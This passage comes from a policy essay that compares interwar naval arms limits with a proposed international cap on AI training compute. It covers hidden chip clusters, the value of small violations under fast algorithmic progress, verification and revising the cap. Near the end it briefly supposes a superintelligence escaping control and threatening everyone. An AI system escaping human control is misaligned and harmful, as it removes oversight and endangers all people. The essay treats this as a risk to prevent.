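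| Cost of a copy | As much as another ship | Close to nothing |
| Gains outside the limit | Torpedoes, radar, training, aircraft | Better algorithms and data, more computing while the model runs |
| Stand-in for retaliation | Competitive building | Competitive training, sanctions, sabotage, force |

Battleships and AI models differ most in how long they take to build. An H100 can do about 990 trillion calculations a second, and Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates that training uses half of a chip's capacity. At that rate, the 16 chips that a state could keep unmonitored would take four years to do 10^24 calculations, about as long as a battleship took to build. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would take 23 days, and one of 10,000 would take 56 hours.

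Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres down to about 10,000 H100s. A site just below that size might escape detection and could complete a forbidden run in about two and a half days. Watching for the run itself would be nearly useless, so the draft tracks chips instead. The supply chain makes this more practical, because Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them on machines that only ASML produces. A naval equivalent would have been to monitor the few factories that could make heavy guns and armour plate.

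Very large data centres are at least as visible as battleships were. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That estimate is more useful than any Britain or the United States ever had for the *Yamato*. But it covers only capacity, and a monitor would also need to know what the chips had been used for.

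A state that discovers a violation could respond quickly if it still had its own chips. Britain in 1936 needed a free slipway, armour and four years to respond, whereas an AI power could switch its data centres from running existing models to training new ones. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining chips also shorten the time a violator needs for breakout. Destroying the chips and the factories might lengthen that time to a decade or more, but would also end most permitted uses of AI.

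The cap also misses many improvements in AI that hardly affect training compute, much as Japan's Type 93 torpedo hardly affected a cruiser's tonnage. A developer can improve the training data, or let a finished model compute for longer before it answers. Scher and colleagues cover part of this by limiting further training of existing models to 10^23 calculations. Running a finished model would stay legal, and Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year.

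### What a 20 per cent violation is worth

Suppose a state secretly trains a model with 20 per cent more compute than a cap allows, an excess about as large as the *Bismarck*'s. Its rivals can catch up without breaking the cap by improving their algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability they get from a given amount of compute. If efficiency grows by a factor of r each year, the violator's lead is

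months of lead = 12 × ln(1.2) / ln(r).

The newest estimate, in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), puts r at about 2.5, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. The violation is worth 2.4 months of progress if r is 2.5, five months if it is 1.5, and one month if it is 7.5. But Tadepalli focused mainly on the compute needed to run models, and pooled one estimate of that with three for training. For a cap on training compute, only the training figure is relevant, and it may be higher. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of 10, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50.

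The table shows the lead in months for several published rates and for larger violations.

| Source | Yearly gain in efficiency | 20 per cent over the cap | Twice the cap | Ten times the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5-fold | 2.4 | 9.0 | 30 |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3-fold | 2.0 | 7.6 | 25 |
| *From AGI to ASI* | 6-fold | 1.2 | 4.6 | 15 |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 1.0 | 3.6 | 12 |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 0.5 | 2.0 | 6.7 |

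The 3-fold figure, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), also concerns running models. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports the 6-fold figure for modern models. The highest figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracked the least compute any model had needed to reach a given score.

AI prices fall when chips improve or companies cut their margins, as well as when algorithms get better. *The Price of Progress* found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, but only about 3-fold of that came from better algorithms. Treating the full 10-fold fall as a gain in efficiency would make the 20 per cent violation look too small, at just under a month of progress.

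A two-month lead matters more for AI models than it would have for battleships, because the models change faster. According to figures that Tadepalli takes from METR, which evaluates AI models, the length of software task a model can complete with a 50 per cent success rate has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At that pace, the tasks would become more than two thousand times longer in the four years it took to build a battleship. Part of the growth comes from larger training runs, which a cap would stop. If software accounts for 46 per cent of the growth, Tadepalli's baseline figure, a 2.4-month lead would let a model handle tasks about a fifth longer than rival models can, a real but probably modest advantage.

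MIRI's draft would also restrict research into more efficient training, and by this calculation, the more those restrictions slowed algorithmic progress, the longer a small excess of compute would keep its value. If they cut the yearly gain to 1.2-fold, the same 20 per cent violation would be worth a full year of progress.

### When a short lead could be decisive

A lead of two months could decide the outcome if progress sped up sharply during those months. AI systems already do part of the research that improves AI. Tadepalli asks under what conditions this could become self-sustaining, so that progress keeps accelerating with a fixed stock of chips and human researchers. In the model, AI must take over research tasks fast enough that the work left to humans does not limit overall progress, and the amount of research it does per unit of compute must grow fast enough to offset the growing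 difficulty of finding new ideas.

Tadepalli calculates a return for each condition, which holds if the return exceeds 1. The central estimates are 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability, since the inputs are so uncertain, but it is high enough to treat sustained acceleration as a real possibility.

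Faster AI progress would turn the same lead in time into a larger lead in capability. A state two months ahead of a rival on the same path is 12 per cent more capable if capability doubles every year, but four times as capable if it doubles every month. Hidden armour had no such effect, because a heavier battleship did not help its owner design the next one.

A short lead could also matter if it let one state cross a military threshold first. Dodge and Hochberg cite Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown security flaws across every major operating system and browser. A state that reached such a capability two months before its rival could exploit those flaws before anyone repaired them. As in the carrier battles of 1942, striking first could matter more than a moderate advantage in numbers. Whether such an attack could cripple a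 major power is much less certain. A rival might already know of similar flaws, and its most important systems might not be exposed.

Daley concludes that two states will warn each other of large training runs only if neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. If a lead could last, the leading state has little reason to reveal it. States can therefore agree on monitoring most easily when short leads matter little, which is also when they need it least.

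### Stricter verification than nuclear arms control

One could infer from the naval case that AI needs stricter verification than nuclear weapons do. A government with missiles on hidden submarines can overlook some of a rival's extra warheads because it could still retaliate. If an AI violation could produce something that no reserve force could undo, even a small violation of that kind may be too serious to overlook.

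Scher and colleagues reason this way when they compare their draft with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without signing it, and North Korea did so after leaving it. People still generally credit the treaty with keeping the number of nuclear states down. Scher and colleagues think an AI agreement with the same record would fail, because creating superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once".

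The worked example suggests the objection that inspectors do not need to measure declared training runs very precisely, since a 20 per cent error makes a difference of a few months at most. They do need to find undeclared clusters, which could exceed the cap many times over. The naval powers were good at noticing whole ships but bad at estimating their weight. If AI monitors did equally well at the equivalent tasks, that might be tolerable. But a cluster of 1,000 chips is much easier to conceal than a battleship, so the most important task, finding what has not been declared, is harder than it was for navies.

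Stricter verification may also prevent the agreement it is meant to protect. As in Coe and Vaynman's model, inspection reveals more than whether a state is complying. Daley notes that a data centre monitor might learn, among other things, how fast a country can assemble computing power and which sites do national security work. He describes a loop in which a state restricts access because it fears spying, the restriction creates more doubt, and opponents at home use that doubt to demand more access.

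His main remedy is to design monitoring systems that report as little as possible beyond compliance and let the inspected state check what they collected. He calls it conjecture whether this would work against a determined government. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip-based monitoring that could resist competent state agencies. Until then, they would rely on inspectors with physical access to the chips, the kind of access that makes governments nervous.

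Barnett answers by citing the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspection despite deep distrust. The treaties show that rivals can accept such inspection, but both sides had assured retaliation by then, and a state that regarded its AI industry as its main source of future strength would have more to lose from inspection.

### More frequent revision

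A different inference is that the parties to an AI agreement should put more effort into revising its limits than into measuring compliance precisely. At Tadepalli's central rate, 2.4 months of algorithmic progress helps a legal training run as much as 20 per cent more compute helps a cheater. If the parties revised the cap once a year, a run within the cap would, by the time of the revision, achieve what had taken 2.5 times as much compute when they set it. After three years, the interval between review conferences in MIRI's draft, the factor would be almost 16.

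Besides providing for those conferences, MIRI's draft would let the head of its technical body lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. Daley also wants short, revisable cycles of joint testing, because he regards training compute as a temporary proxy.

The veto is a weakness because a state that benefits from an outdated cap can keep it by refusing to agree to a new one. In 1938 three friendly governments took almost five months to agree on a higher size limit for battleships. Tightening a cap would be harder, since the parties would have to keep giving up training runs that had been legal. Daley warns that opponents gain the advantage if they can treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify the agreement, and each revision would give them another chance to do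 this.

Revising the limits also stops working once they reach a single chip. Under MIRI's draft, states need not monitor groups of up to 16 H100s. If efficiency rose 2.5-fold a year, that number would have to fall to one chip in about three years to keep the same level of protection. At Epoch AI's 10-fold rate, it would take 14 months. After that, inspectors would have to watch individual machines. Scher and colleagues accept this and conclude that the agreement must restrict research as well. Verifying that restriction would mean interviewing and tracking thousands or tens of thousands of researchers, so a plan for frequent revision would still need intrusive verification.

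Sudden advances are a further difficulty, because even a review every few months could come too late. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer design behind today's language models reduced the compute needed 7.2-fold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

But the cap might slow the progress that makes revision necessary. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that most algorithmic progress so far has favoured large training runs, so gains could run out if runs stopped growing. Epoch AI describes an experiment consistent with this, in which a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 calculations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds generally, the rates in the table overstate how fast a fixed cap would become outdated.

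Although this is a good reason to doubt any fixed schedule, it only weakly supports an end to revising. The experiments ran at no more than about a millionth of the compute that MIRI's cap would allow. Researchers working under a cap would also look for methods that suit small runs, as university laboratories already do. And Epoch AI thinks much of the measured progress came from better data, which may depend less on scale.

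### Where the analogy fails

An inspector who arrives after an AI model has been trained has much less to examine than one who arrives after a warship has been built. A finished ship still has its tonnage, and in 1945 Allied officers could compare the German navy's files with what they knew of the hulls. Once a training run ends, the chips are used for something else, and the size of the remaining model file does not reveal how much computation went into training it.

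Unlike the interwar naval powers, the United States and China have nuclear weapons. Japan could hope to win a war by destroying a fleet, but an AI lead would not let either country win one unless that lead also allowed it to disable the other's nuclear forces or gave it a kind of power that nuclear threats could not deter. Otherwise, each country could still retaliate, so both governments can tolerate larger violations than the naval powers could. The naval analogy fits best if AI undermines deterrence, which some of MIRI's sources warn about but nobody has shown.

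The analogy fails in another way if MIRI is right about the danger. An overweight battleship threatened only its owner's rivals, who could restore the balance by building one of their own. A superintelligence that escaped control would threaten everyone, including the state that built it, and training a second one in response would add to the danger. Without the option of building in response, which was the naval powers' main substitute for retaliation, states would be left with sanctions, sabotage and force. Barnett admits that leaders might be unwilling to use force, but expects that those worried enough to restrain their own AI companies would also enforce the rules. In the 1930s, governments that had accepted limits on their own fleets still seldom confronted the states that broke those limits.

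Finally, battleships earned no money, and only a few governments could build them. Companies train AI models to sell, so a cap would reduce their revenue every year it lasted, and they would lobby against it. A released model can also spread to people who never signed an agreement, whereas a ship built in violation of the naval treaties stayed with the navy that had built it.
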